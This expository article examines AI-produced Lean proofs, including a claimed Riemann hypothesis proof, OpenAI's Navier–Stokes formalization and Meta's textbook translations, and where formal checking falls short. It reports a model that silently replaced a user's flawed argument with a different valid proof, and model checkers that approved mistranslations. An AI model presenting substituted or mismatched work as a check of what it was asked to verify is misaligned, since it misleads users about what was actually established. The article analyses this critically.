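Software can answer the last three questions almost entirely. One such tool, Comparator, exports a proof and checks it again independently. It appeared in June 2026, according to Lean's website.

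The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows how much this can establish. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved a generalised version of it with the model Claude and released about 17 million lines of Lean code. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that no paper accompanied the code. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

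A day later, the Lean community confirmed with two independent tools that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The kernel and several separately written checkers also accepted the proof. None of this required anyone to find the proof plausible or even understand it. But the checks don't show why the hypothesis is true, and mathematicians still have to work out which new ideas the proof contains.

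### Whether the formal statement matches the claim

The Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, so the checkers had a statement to compare with. Many other AI-written proofs have no such reference. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, and fewer than half included Lean code. Xena reports that three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

A paper that comes with Lean code doesn't always have a main result that Lean has checked. Buzzard, quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), estimates that for about 38 of 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes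 with Lean code" could easily assume that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

A statement can also change its meaning when it is translated into Lean, even if the translation looks right. Bastounis and colleagues define n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. Code that uses this function therefore sets n to 0 without warning, and Lean then accepts theorems about a number that the original text failed to define.

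### Whether the prose matches the formal proof

The written argument may be wrong even when the formal statement is right. Bastounis and colleagues show this with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and both factors are nonnegative when x is at least −1.

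The user asked the model to write the argument in Lean. The model found the correct factorisation and returned a valid proof. Lean verified the theorem and this new proof, but not the user's original argument. Asking for a formal version can therefore hide an error in the prose, just as a judge can hide one by repairing a solution as it reads.

The usual procedure encourages such repairs. A model writes a formal proof, runs Lean, and revises the proof until Lean accepts it. This loop doesn't reward the model for keeping the original reasoning, just as outcome-based training doesn't reward a solver for valid steps. Repairing errors can be useful, and Scientific American describes it as a strength that one company's translation systems can correct minor errors in papers. It becomes a problem when readers take the formal proof as evidence that the original prose reasoning is correct.

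Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches in one of the best-known AI proofs of autumn 2026. In September, OpenAI announced a proof that, under the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, an initially smooth fluid at rest can develop a singularity in finite time. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to formalize and verify the argument in Lean.

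One estimate in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean version needs m + 5, so it is weaker. The paper's proof sums a series whose terms shrink like the inverse cube of the frequency, while the Lean proof uses a series with inverse fourth powers. A bound on the effect of pressure also has a different form in Lean and a substantially different proof.

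The theorem holds despite these differences, because Lean accepted a complete formal proof that doesn't use the paper's stronger estimate. Bastounis and colleagues show that Lean has not checked some of the paper's steps, so mathematicians still need to review those steps in the ordinary way. They don't claim that the paper is wrong.

They also argue that no AI system can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. A text may define a number by assuming that some equation has no solutions, and no general method can decide whether an arbitrary equation of this kind has any. A translator therefore can't always tell whether a definition makes sense. The result covers all possible texts and also applies to human translators who follow a fixed method. We can't infer from it how often a good translator would fail on ordinary papers.

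In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Lean checked the proofs, but Meta relied mainly on language models to check whether the translated statements meant the same as the originals. Lean experts soon found that the models had approved many mistranslations, some of them serious. For one book, Meta had reported that 56% of the target statements were formalized, but a reviewer, Jack McCarthy, could not find one without a fatal error.
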